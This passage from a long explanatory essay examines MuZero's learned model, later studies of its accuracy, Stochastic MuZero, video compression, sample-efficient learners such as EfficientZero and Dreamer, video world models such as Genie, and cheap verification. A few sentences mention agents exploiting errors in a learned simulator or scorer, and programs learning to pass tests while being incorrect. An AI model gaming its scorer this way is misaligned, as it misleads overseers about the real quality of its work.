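This loss does not compare the hidden state with the board, so MuZero can represent a position in any way that lets it predict rewards, values and policies accurately. Earlier learned models were mostly trained to predict the next screen pixel by pixel, which uses most of a network's capacity on detail that makes no difference to the player.

The principle behind MuZero's approach is *value equivalence*. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give a formal version that they credit to Christopher Grimm and others. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the true value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ its value according to the model. In the strict form, a model is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

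$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } s$$

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a model's values given the errors in its transitions. Value equivalence requires only that the model produce the right values, whatever its transitions. A model for steering a delivery van could therefore omit the colour of passing cars and still be perfect for steering, but it could not be used later to count the red ones.

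For the equation to guarantee that planning in the model finds the best possible behaviour, $\Pi$ must include every deterministic policy, even bad and untried ones, but MuZero's training data come only from policies it has followed. Grimm's group proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in value equivalence, so reducing that loss helps. This doesn't guarantee that a trained MuZero model is value equivalent, and He and colleagues found that theirs was not.

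### What MuZero no longer needed, and what it still had

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero used the rules inside its search.

| Use of the rules | AlphaZero's search | MuZero's search |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | The rules give the exact board | The dynamics function gives a hidden state |
| Legal moves | The rules remove illegal moves at every position | The rules remove them only at the current position |
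| End of the game | The search stops and uses the true result | The search may run on past the end and relies on predicted values |

The second replacement works because illegal moves never occur in the recorded games, so the network soon learns to give them almost no probability deeper in the tree. The third works because training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result after the game is over.

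The claim that MuZero mastered these games without knowing the rules is true only of its search. Outside the search, a simulator of the real game listed the legal moves whenever MuZero had to play, returned the correct next position after each move, determined who had won at the end, and could always be restarted. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to play practice games and 16 to train on them, and kept the latest million games for training.

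The design of MuZero's inputs also relied on some knowledge of the rules. In chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the network the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly. They presumably had in mind the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program cannot learn that rule from eight positions, and foreseeing the problem required knowledge of chess.

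MuZero gave up only one of the four advantages of a perfect simulator, the freedom to return to any state. During a practice game, it never went back to a real position to try another move. But it could start a new game from the same starting position at any time, and a lost game only used a little electricity.

### Results, and the effect of longer searches

MuZero reached AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation for each position in the search. DeepMind also tested it on 57 Atari games, converting each score to a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The median was 2,041%, from River Raid, where MuZero scored about 323,000 points and the human tester about 17,000.

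The previous record holder, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%. R2D2 learns directly from experience without a model to plan with, so the learned model made only a modest difference on this measure. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, and its mean score was about a quarter higher. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pacman with R2D2's learning objective and no search. This version learned more slowly and ended up far below the full MuZero. The experiment covered only one game, but it is better evidence for the value of planning than the medians because the network and the amount of training were the same.

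MuZero did worse than the human tester on six of the 57 games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where the tester scored over 4,700 and 6,400 points respectively. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past several obstacles before earning any points. Until the program happens to earn a reward, its model has no examples from which to learn which situations lead to rewards, and searching in that model won't help. Langford complained in 2016 that DeepMind's Atari programs explored only locally, and these zeros suggest that adding a learned model did little to solve the problem.

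The experiment most relevant to the simulator compares searches of different lengths. AlphaZero and MuZero had both trained at Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained programs up to 10 seconds a move. If small errors in the learned model had spoiled long searches, MuZero should have fallen behind as the time increased. It kept up with AlphaZero even when searches were about 100 times longer than in training. In Go, the experiment showed no loss in playing strength from replacing the exact rules with a learned approximation.

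On Atari, by contrast, MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move, and its average score rose only until about 100, then levelled off and declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. Search also had less to add, since MuZero already played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to taking the policy's first choice, whereas in Go, AlphaGo Zero had lost more than 2,000 Elo points without search. Both explanations may be right, and the experiment cannot separate them.

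### Later studies of the learned model

To look for the errors directly, researchers at Delft and Leiden (He et al.) trained 30 MuZero programs to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (a version of Lunar Lander without randomness) and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They then compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the actual game gave for the same actions.

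The predictions were nearly perfect over one or two steps, but the errors grew steadily over five or ten, even when the model was evaluating the policy that had produced its training data. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, by how likely the program was to choose it. The model evaluated less likely sequences less accurately.

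That pattern matters because planning is meant to find a better policy than the one the program already follows. He and colleagues tested this by using models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same programs followed later, when they were more skilled. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models' evaluations were badly inaccurate. If a model doesn't rate a better policy as better, searching longer with that model won't find the policy. The medical simulator in the previous section was similarly unreliable for treatments that no doctor had tried.

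He and colleagues also ran the search with and without the policy's guidance. They removed the value network for this test, so the program had to play each imagined line forward in the model. Without guidance, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, though search in the true game did not. With guidance, search in the learned model did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than with search in the true game. In MuZero, the policy therefore keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is reliable, as well as saving time by directing the search to promising moves, as it does in AlphaZero.

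In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had already tested which uses of search contribute to MuZero's performance. They switched search on and off in different parts of the program and ran it on eight tasks: three arcade games, including Pac-Man-like ones, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scored the results on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

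| Where the program searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Only when computing what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Only when choosing moves during practice | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and when playing the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the network better targets and steered practice towards more useful positions. By the end, the policy had learned nearly everything the search could provide. Searching during the test helped a great deal only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the program swings up a two-jointed pendulum. For most of the other tasks, looking just two steps ahead during training was enough to do well.

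Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the true simulator in fully trained programs. The median gain was only about two percentage points. This is compatible with He's results because the two groups tested different things. He's programs had to rely on the model alone, while Hamrick's kept their value network, so they rarely had to rely on the model over many steps, and started from a policy that was already good.

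A further test shows that an exact simulator can do little by itself. Hamrick's group replaced the usual search with one that tries every move in turn, whether or not the policy favours it. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. This happened because the program now had to evaluate positions that its own play never reached, and its value network gave wrong estimates for them. KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack had a similar cause.

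The same group trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and then tested them in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator worked somewhat better, especially for programs that had seen few mazes. Both did far worse than a program that had practised in the new kind of maze. This is probably the most discouraging result of the three studies for anyone hoping that planning will help a system handle unfamiliar situations, although it comes from one toy game.

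MuZero's strong play is puzzling if its model is this unreliable. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation. The researchers trained fairly small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, each with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In the board games, the pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, errors in small moving objects appeared much sooner. The Breakout pictures lacked the ball even before any imagined step, but the program still played respectably, so the picture-making network may be at fault rather than the hidden state.

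Individual value predictions got worse as MuZero imagined further ahead, but the search uses averages over many positions. In Go the errors went in both directions and largely cancelled, so an average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single late prediction. In Pong the errors all went in the same direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, but they stayed within a narrow range. Guei and colleagues sketch a proof that the search still finds the best move in the long run if the average error shrinks to zero, an assumption that roughly holds in Go but not in Pong.

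They also followed the search past the end of the game. In one Gomoku tree, the search continued after Black had won and gave White five in a row as well, but still predicted a Black win. The predicted result stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end. More simulations continued to help in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, which agrees with the levelling-off DeepMind had seen.

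Go seems unusually well suited to planning with a learned model. The board is simple to encode, nothing is random, and the model's errors tend to cancel. The success of the 10-second searches is good evidence that this kind of planning works in Go, but the Atari and maze results are a reason not to assume that the success carries over to messier environments.

### Chance and hidden information

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, so it cannot represent random outcomes such as dice rolls. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains a subtler problem that follows from this, and tests it on a task in which the agent meets a bear that may be real or a teddy bear.

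Suppose half the bears in a forest are teddies. Hugging a teddy is worth 1, hugging a real bear is worth −1, and running away is worth 0. An experienced agent looks first, hugs teddies and runs from real bears, so entering the forest is worth 0.5 on average. Its records therefore contain only hugs of teddies, and a model that predicts from the actions alone will learn that entering the forest and then hugging is worth 1. If staying at home is worth a certain 0.6, the agent should stay at home, but a two-step search will choose the forest. A one-step search would choose correctly, because the records give the correct average value of entering the forest.

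MuZero still did surprisingly well on such tasks, partly because the learned policy steers the search away from unlikely actions. If fewer than half the bears are teddies, running is the more common response, so the search spends less time on the misleading branch.

DeepMind's remedy was Stochastic MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser describes in a blog post, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022). It splits each step in two. The player's action leads to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon board after one side has moved and before the other has rolled. Chance then leads from the afterstate to the next real state. During training, an extra network receives what happened next and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns how probable each code is. The search chooses actions at one kind of node and samples codes according to those probabilities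 at the other.

Without being told about dice, the program settled on 21 possible outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go it settled on one. It outplayed the strong backgammon program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting while examining far fewer positions. Lacking the rules did not hold it back in the puzzle game 2048, where a new tile appears at random after every move. Schrittwieser reports that it did better than earlier programs that had been given the simulator, while *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts its average at about 510,000 points and calls that comparable to other learning methods.

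As before, a game program rolled fair dice or placed the tiles, applied the rules exactly and kept the score, as often as training required. The dice probabilities were also the same in every game, so they were easy to learn from repetition.

Schrittwieser's post suggests that the method can also handle hidden cards, since these look random to a player who can't see them. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) similarly treats the opponent in chess as part of a random environment, and its program clearly beat a version of MuZero that learned from recorded games. But unlike dice, opponents react. A poker player's bet reveals something about their cards, and how much it reveals depends on how often they bluff. Good players therefore have to randomise their own choices, which is never necessary in chess. The original MuZero paper says that the method does not directly address poker.

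*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces search guided by learned values back to a draughts program of 1959. Until recently, the method worked only in games where both players could see everything. DeepStack, which Schmid helped to build, extended it to poker and beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, but this needed a different kind of search. Because the guarantees are lost with more than two players, the thesis covers only two-player zero-sum games, which excludes most negotiations and markets.

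### Video compression

MuZero's best-known use outside games is at YouTube. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022) applies it to libvpx, an open-source video compression program. The encoder sets how coarsely to store each part of a clip. Finer storage looks better but takes more data, and the whole clip has to stay within a target size. Using more data early leaves less for later scenes, so the problem has the form of a long single-player game.

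Video clips vary greatly in how hard they are to compress, which makes it difficult to write one scoring rule for all of them, so DeepMind had MuZero compete with itself. According to Fortune (2022), the researchers combined quality and size into one number, and MuZero earned a point if it beat its previous best on that clip and nothing otherwise. The target rises as MuZero improves, as it does against a self-play opponent. A 2018 Quanta article had described a hypothetical version of this method for protein folding.

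MuZero compressed 3,062 YouTube clips, a sample size reported by Analytics India Magazine, into files that were on average 6.28% smaller than the encoder's standard method produced at the same measured quality. The Decoder reports an average saving of 4% on the portion of YouTube's videos where Google deployed the system. This is worth a lot of money to a company that delivers so much video, and decades of engineering had already gone into the standard method.

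MuZero's use in video compression is weaker evidence against the objection than it looks, because the task has nearly all the conveniences of a game. The encoder is a computer program, so anyone can compress the same clip repeatedly with different settings and see exactly what each choice leads to. A computer can also calculate the main measure of quality, which compares the pixels of the compressed video with those of the original. This measure is only a proxy for what viewers notice, but it is instant and the same every time. Anton Zhernov of DeepMind told Fortune that the work was "one tiny step into the real world."

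### The two readings

DeepMind hoped to extend MuZero's methods beyond games. The MuZero paper ends with the prospect of applying them to "real-world domains for which there exists no perfect simulator", and its introduction mentions robots, industrial control and intelligent assistants. David Silver, one of its lead researchers, told the BBC that the real world is messy and that "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works".

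There is a good case for this hope. MuZero learned what it needed for superhuman planning from play. Every earlier program that planned at that level had been given the exact rules, so it had been reasonable to think they were necessary. In Go, MuZero's model still worked well in searches far longer than any used in its training. Value equivalence also partly answers Timothy B. Lee's argument that engineers can't simulate a rocket atom by atom and must therefore know in advance what to leave out. MuZero's training kept whatever helped to predict rewards and discarded the rest, without anyone specifying what to leave out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats MuZero as one member of a larger family of planners with learned models, including versions for continuous actions such as the force a robot applies.

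A sceptic can accept all of that and still object that MuZero's experience came from a perfect simulator. In every one of these experiments, it learned from a computer program that ran fast, followed its rules exactly and reported the score, although MuZero could use the program only by playing. The model also learned what to leave out by seeing what mattered over a huge number of games, including a great many losses. A fuel tank that sloshes once in fifty launches would have to cause trouble several times before a learned model took account of it, and a rocket would be lost each time. The finding by He that the models fail on unfamiliar actions strengthens this objection, since an engineer with a new design is asking about exactly those actions.

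The sceptic has the stronger case about the open world, but two premises of the objection need revising. Premise 3 held that nothing else in the method makes up for a missing supply. MuZero is a counterexample for one supply, the exact simulator that AlphaZero consulted during its search, because a learned model replaced it without loss in three board games. Premise 1 attributed the success of self-play to an exact simulator. That is too strong if "simulator" means rules that the search can look up, but it may still be true if it means an exact world to practise in that takes little compute to run. The parts of premise 1 about the score and the practice stand, since MuZero had both in full.

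No result in a game could refute premise 2, that most open-world tasks lack at least one of the supplies, because it is a claim about open-world tasks. Video compression shows only that some valuable work outside games has all of them. MuZero does not challenge premise 4 either, because none of its experiments involved a field where observations come slowly.

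## How much experience learning takes

MuZero learned its model from an enormous amount of play, far more than a hospital or a rocket company could supply. Researchers have since drastically cut the amount needed for some tasks. The scarcity of practice in the open world matters less when a learner needs less of it.

*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves per unit of experience, and *compute efficiency* is how much it improves per unit of computation. A program can often increase its sample efficiency by giving up some compute efficiency, for example by training on each recorded game many times. This is usually not worthwhile in Go, where new games are very easy to generate, but it could be well worthwhile in medicine, where one more observation may require a patient and several years.

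*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) measures sample efficiency by giving every program the same small amount of play and comparing the scores. In an online exchange about the paper, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the natural unit was the number of frames, or screens. Yudkowsky thought a higher score meant little by itself and wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to catch up. That is harder to find out, because Atari programs often stop improving and may never catch up.

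### Training budgets as lived time

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so the 20 billion frames that MuZero used for each game amount to 10.6 years of play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero Reanalyze, a version that needs less play because it searches old recordings again with its latest network to produce new training targets. The Atari 100k benchmark allows even less play, with a limit of 100,000 decisions per game, each lasting four frames.

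| Training budget | Time for one player |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 21 million games of Go | 11,500 years at five games a day |
| R2D2, 37.5 billion frames per Atari game | 19.8 years without a break |
| MuZero, 20 billion frames per game | 10.6 years |
| MuZero Reanalyze, 200 million frames per game | 39 days |
| Atari 100k, 400,000 frames per game | about 2 hours |

MuZero reached a median of 2,041% of the human tester's score. Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that used a hundredth of the experience, reached 731%. Both trained for 12 hours.

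MuZero fitted its 10.6 years into those 12 hours by playing many games at once. Experimenters can also work in parallel. At one trial a day, a single laboratory would take over 13,000 years to run five million trials, roughly the number of games AlphaGo Zero played, but a thousand laboratories working at that rate could finish in about 14 years. Parallel work helps less when each round depends on the one before. MuZero's players switched to an updated network every 1,000 training steps, so a run of a million steps used about a thousand versions in turn, each learning from the play of earlier ones. If every round had to wait for a five-year survival rate, a thousand rounds would take 5,000 years, however many patients took part. Fewer rounds might well have been enough, since nobody designed MuZero to keep the number low.

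### Two hours of Atari

With two hours of play per game, EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built on MuZero Reanalyze, reached a median human-normalized score of 109% on the 26 games of Atari 100k. MuZero reached 23% when they ran it with the same amount of play, and the best earlier program reached 41.5%. EfficientZero did about as well as DQN, an older Atari program that had needed 500 times as much play.

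Most of the improvement came from learning more from each screen. MuZero corrects its model only when it mispredicts rewards, values or policies, and two hours of play may contain few rewards. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state the model predicts after an action with an encoding of the screen that actually followed, and trains the model to bring its prediction closer to that encoding. A hidden state contains at least several hundred numbers, while a reward is only one, so each screen corrects the model in much more detail. When the researchers removed this comparison, the median fell to 34%.

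EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it's easy to see that a badly placed paddle will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. Without this change, the median was 55%.

The third change corrects for old recordings, which come from when the program was less skilled. EfficientZero uses fewer of the rewards from older recordings and estimates the rest with a new search under its current policy. Removing that correction lowered the median to about 84%.

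The first of these results complicates the case for value equivalence, the idea that a model can ignore whatever doesn't affect the score. The idea may be sound, but a learner needs a lot of scored play to discover what it can ignore. When it has little play to learn from, it learns faster by also predicting things other than the score.

EfficientZero's mean score of 194% is less impressive than it looks, because over a quarter of it came from Breakout, where the program scored 414 points and the human tester about 30. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games, and in Private Eye it scored 97 points to the tester's nearly 70,000. An explanatory essay, *EfficientZero*, notes that the benchmark leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where even the first reward is hard to find. MuZero had scored zero in that game after 10.6 years of play.

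Christiano doubted the result mattered much outside Atari. He thought reaching this level was mostly a matter of learning to see the screen, and that doing so from 100,000 frames wasn't much like anything people do or pay for. He would have been surprised if the paper turned out to be crucial to getting robots to learn.

The emulator still gave EfficientZero exact transitions and an exact score. Its 100,000 decisions in each game fit into two hours of play only because Atari games move fast. If each decision took a day to show its effect, the same number of decisions would take 274 years.

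### Practising in imagination

The Dreamer programs need less real experience because they practice mostly inside a learned model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. While the program plays, it trains a network to compress each screen into a short code, to predict the next code from the current one and the action, and to rebuild the screen from the code. Starting from recorded moments, it predicts the next 16 steps and uses those predictions to improve its policy. A separate network estimates the rewards after those steps. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 doesn't search before it moves.

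DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings or a hand-made sequence of lessons. A player has to collect or craft 12 items in order, in a newly generated world each time, and experienced people need about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, which took nine days to run on one graphics chip. The researchers simplified the task by changing the rule for breaking blocks so that the program didn't have to hold a key down for a long time. Finding one diamond in 58 days is also far from finding them reliably.

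More computation reduced the amount of play DreamerV3 needed. In tests on two simpler games, larger networks scored higher and learned from less play, and so did networks that trained more often on each recorded step. In these games, more processing extracted more from the same observations, which bears on the objection's second conclusion, that more intelligence brings limited gains where observations are slow. The tests don't show how long that would continue. A later section discusses the minimum number of experiments needed to settle a question.

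Dreamer 4 gave up live practice altogether. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings that paid players had made of themselves in Minecraft, along with their mouse movements and key presses. Training had three stages:

1. The program learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. It learned to imitate the players and to predict when they completed a task, such as crafting a pickaxe. The labels came from the game's own log of events.
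3. It practised inside its own video predictions, starting from recorded moments. Its learned reward predictor scored each attempt, and a penalty kept its behaviour close to what it had learned by imitation.

The researchers then ran the program in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's earlier program, which had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got further than making sticks.

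After practising in its imagined world, Dreamer 4 succeeded more often in the real game than it had after imitation alone. It also reached each item sooner, and it gained most on the hardest items. This is good evidence that practice in a learned world can improve performance outside it, at least in Minecraft.

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of 106 days of play, nearly twice as much experience as DreamerV3 had, though it also had the harder job of using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. It avoided clumsy practice, which does little harm in a game but is dangerous on a road or in an operating theatre, because the paid players in the recordings had already done the exploring and knew how to find diamonds.

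Only a small part of the recordings needed to include the players' actions. With actions for just 100 hours and plain video for the rest, the model's predictions reached 85% of the accuracy of a version trained with all the actions on one measure of picture quality, and 100% on another. The researchers also withheld all actions from two regions of the game that look quite unlike the rest, and the model still reached 76% and 80% there. A lot of video exists without any record of the actions taken, so this could greatly increase the supply of usable experience. However, actions transfer less easily between settings in the physical world than in Minecraft, where moving the mouse does the same thing everywhere.

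### Learning on real robots

Dreamer has also learned on physical robots. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu, Danijar Hafner and colleagues placed a four-legged robot on its back and let it learn from scratch, without a simulator. It learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour. The researchers then began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or get back up.

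As in the games, the robot needed less real-world experience because it did most of its practice in a learned model, which data from its real movements kept accurate. It had no ready-made simulator, but its score was still easy to compute, since a formula based on its posture and speed could reward it many times a second. Failure meant falling over, and the robot could try again from wherever it lay.

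This is a counterexample to the view that trial-and-error learning needs a fast simulator, but it covers tasks in which a body gets immediate feedback from its movements. An hour of walking provides thousands of steps to learn from, whereas a clinical trial may produce no new information in that time.

### Worlds learned from video

Building a separate model for each robot or game still requires experience of that robot or game. A more ambitious approach is to train one model on large amounts of video and use it for many tasks. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) reports that Jack Parker-Holder of Google DeepMind hopes for a "Move 37 moment" for agents that act in physical or virtual spaces, a reference to the move with which AlphaGo surprised experts in 2016.

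Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of internet video. It predicts a numerical summary of what comes next rather than the picture itself, so it doesn't have to guess details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Meta then trained it further on about 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. A person gives the program a picture of the desired result. The program tests sequences of movements in the model, picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, carries out the first movement, and repeats the process with a new camera image.

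Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% when robot arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories that had contributed no training data, so video replaced a good deal of robot practice. The tasks were short, though, and the model planned only a few movements ahead. For the longer tasks, researchers also had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages.

DeepMind's Genie models generate images directly. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns a text prompt into a scene a user can move around in. It produces 24 frames a second, each based on the frames so far and the user's latest action. No separate program tracks where objects are, so if a user turns away from a building and back again, the model has to reproduce it from earlier frames.

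Reports differ on how long such a world stays consistent. Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that Genie 3 stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its memory of a place lasted up to one. TechSpot later reported about a minute, citing a Google talk. DeepMind announced its successor, Genie 4, in October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* gives it two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), a Japanese report on the public release, puts continuous use of Genie 4 at about one minute and of Genie 3 at up to three. Some of these figures describe visual memory and others the length of a session, which probably explains part of the disagreement. By any of these figures, the world would lose consistency or end long before an experienced Minecraft player found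 a diamond.

Apart from the problem of length, Genie 3 struggled to model several independent characters interacting, as Timothy B. Lee's traffic officer scenario would require. People in Genie 4 move more naturally and can speak, but Mynavi News reports that complex physical interactions remain unsolved. A Gemini language model can also assess from Genie 4's images whether each step of a task has succeeded. An agent trained that way would depend on a learned simulator and a learned scorer, and could score well by exploiting errors in either.

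There is little evidence yet that agents trained in Genie do better outside it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave SIMA, DeepMind's game-playing agent, goals to reach in Genie 3 worlds, but they did this to check that the two systems worked together. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which Genie 4 simulated the steps of a robot's task, but gives no result from a real robot. It also reports that Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. This suggests commercial confidence, but comparing the cars' driving with and without the simulator would be more informative.

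Parker-Holder told Engadget (*Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated*) that nobody would use Genie 3 as a "sole training environment", but that it could reveal unsafe behaviour even if its worlds were imperfect. That seems right, because an agent's owners would learn much more from seeing it drive into a crowd in a slightly inaccurate simulated city than from seeing it drive well there.

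### Records in place of practice

EfficientZero began with random weights, so its two hours with a game were all the experience it had. The human testers also had about two hours, but they already knew from many years in the world that things fall, that keys open doors and that skulls probably mean danger.

In a 2018 study, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a simple video game. They made versions with the same rules but without useful visual clues, so that a ladder, for instance, no longer looked like a ladder. People who played the original finished it in about two minutes on average, while a separate group playing a version without most of these clues took about 20. Much of what looks like fast human learning is therefore the use of knowledge people already had.

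Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, which gives them a head start on the particular tasks they practise later. This first stage isn't sample-efficient. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take one person roughly 85,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Training on that much text was practical only because people had already written it.

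*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares Dreamer 4 to language models because both learn from a large body of human data and then improve by trial and error on sequences they generate themselves. The Dreamer 4 experiments also suggest that general data helps an agent, but less than recordings of the task itself. One rival agent started from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, and learned to imitate the same Minecraft players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and did better than an imitator trained from scratch, but worse than one that had first learned to predict Minecraft video.

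AlphaZero could learn without records of human games because it could play new games quickly and score them perfectly using the rules. A medical program built without the medical literature would have to repeat centuries of observation, much of it on dying patients.

Contrary to premise 3, human records can make up for a missing simulator, score or supply of practice in many tasks. Somebody had to discover which chemicals explode when mixed, but a program that has read about it doesn't need to find out again, and the same reading helps with thousands of other tasks. The first conclusion, that success at Go is little evidence of success in the open world, may still be true. But it is much less important than it seemed in 2018, because a different kind of system can get started in the open world without AlphaZero's advantages.

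A defender of the objection can reply that this concedes the main point, since the records exist because other people had already spent a very long time watching, measuring and failing. Records also have gaps. Failed experiments often go unpublished, and skilled workers leave much of what they know unwritten because nobody needs to be told. A new disease or an untested material may have hardly any records to learn from.

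That reply succeeds for premise 4, which concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. But people can still draw new conclusions from existing records. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. By reading both, he worked out that fish oil might help, without making any new observations. Testing this took a clinical trial, published in 1989, which found that fish oil helped some of the patients.

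## Cheap verification and what happens when the scorer is wrong

Don Swanson came up with the fish-oil idea using only a library, and a clinical trial supported it three years later. AlphaZero's training had no such delay, because the rules of Go determined the result of every practice game as soon as it ended. A *verifier* is whatever scores an attempt, such as the rules of Go, a program that checks proofs, or a clinical trial. *Cheap verification* is scoring that is fast, inexpensive, accurate and hard to fool, so that a training program can repeat it millions of times.

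### The parts of a cheap check

The definition depends on people agreeing about what success is, and for many tasks they don't. The rough comparison of six tasks below therefore includes that agreement as a fifth requirement.

| Task | Agreed standard | Speed | Cost of a check | Accuracy | Resistance to being fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Go | Complete under formal rules | Instant | Almost nothing | Exact | High |
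| Formal proof | Complete for the theorem as written | Usually seconds or minutes | Very low | Nearly exact | High |
| Program with tests | Partial, since tests cover only some of what users want | Seconds to hours | Low | Depends on the tests | Often low |
| Drug candidate | Broad, with disputes about side effects | Years | Very high | Good in a large trial | Fairly high |
| Business plan | Profit, but over a disputed period | Years | The cost of running the business | Poor, because luck matters too | Low |
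| Policy decision | Disputed | Years or decades | Very high | Poor, because nobody sees the alternative | Low |

In some ways a drug trial is a better verifier than a set of software tests. Random assignment and hidden placebos make its results hard to game, and regulators largely settle in advance what it has to show. But drug development is so slow that a learning system can hardly practise on trials at all. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a February conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, Hassabis put the average time for a new drug at ten years. A computer can run software tests thousands of times an hour, which gives a learning system plenty of practice. However, a program can pass every test and still be wrong, so the system can learn to write incorrect programs that pass.

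Proof checkers come closest to Go. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The program checks only the theorem as written, so a mistake in translating the original problem can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) generalises this point with a model of how much human work AI-assisted tasks require. In the model, automatic checking reduces the effort of inspecting and correcting results but not the effort of deciding what to ask for. If a tenth of a project's 1,000 decisions are new, a person still has to make those 100, however good the tests are.

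Policy decisions have a more basic problem, which is that people disagree about which policy is best. If seven people in ten prefer one housing policy and three prefer another, a scorer that always returns the same verdict must contradict at least three of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a general version of this result, that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where people disagree about the same answer. Defining success as whatever the majority prefers would make the score easy to compute, but it would change the task from choosing a good policy to choosing a popular one.

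### Wei's verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the importance of checking into a prediction. In a blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he argued that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He was writing when *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* had become a standard way to improve language models. In this method, a model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check, and the check is the reward. Wei listed five conditions that make a task trainable:

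1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The score follows the real quality of a solution as closely as possible.
5. The score is graded, so that one can rank many solutions to the same problem.

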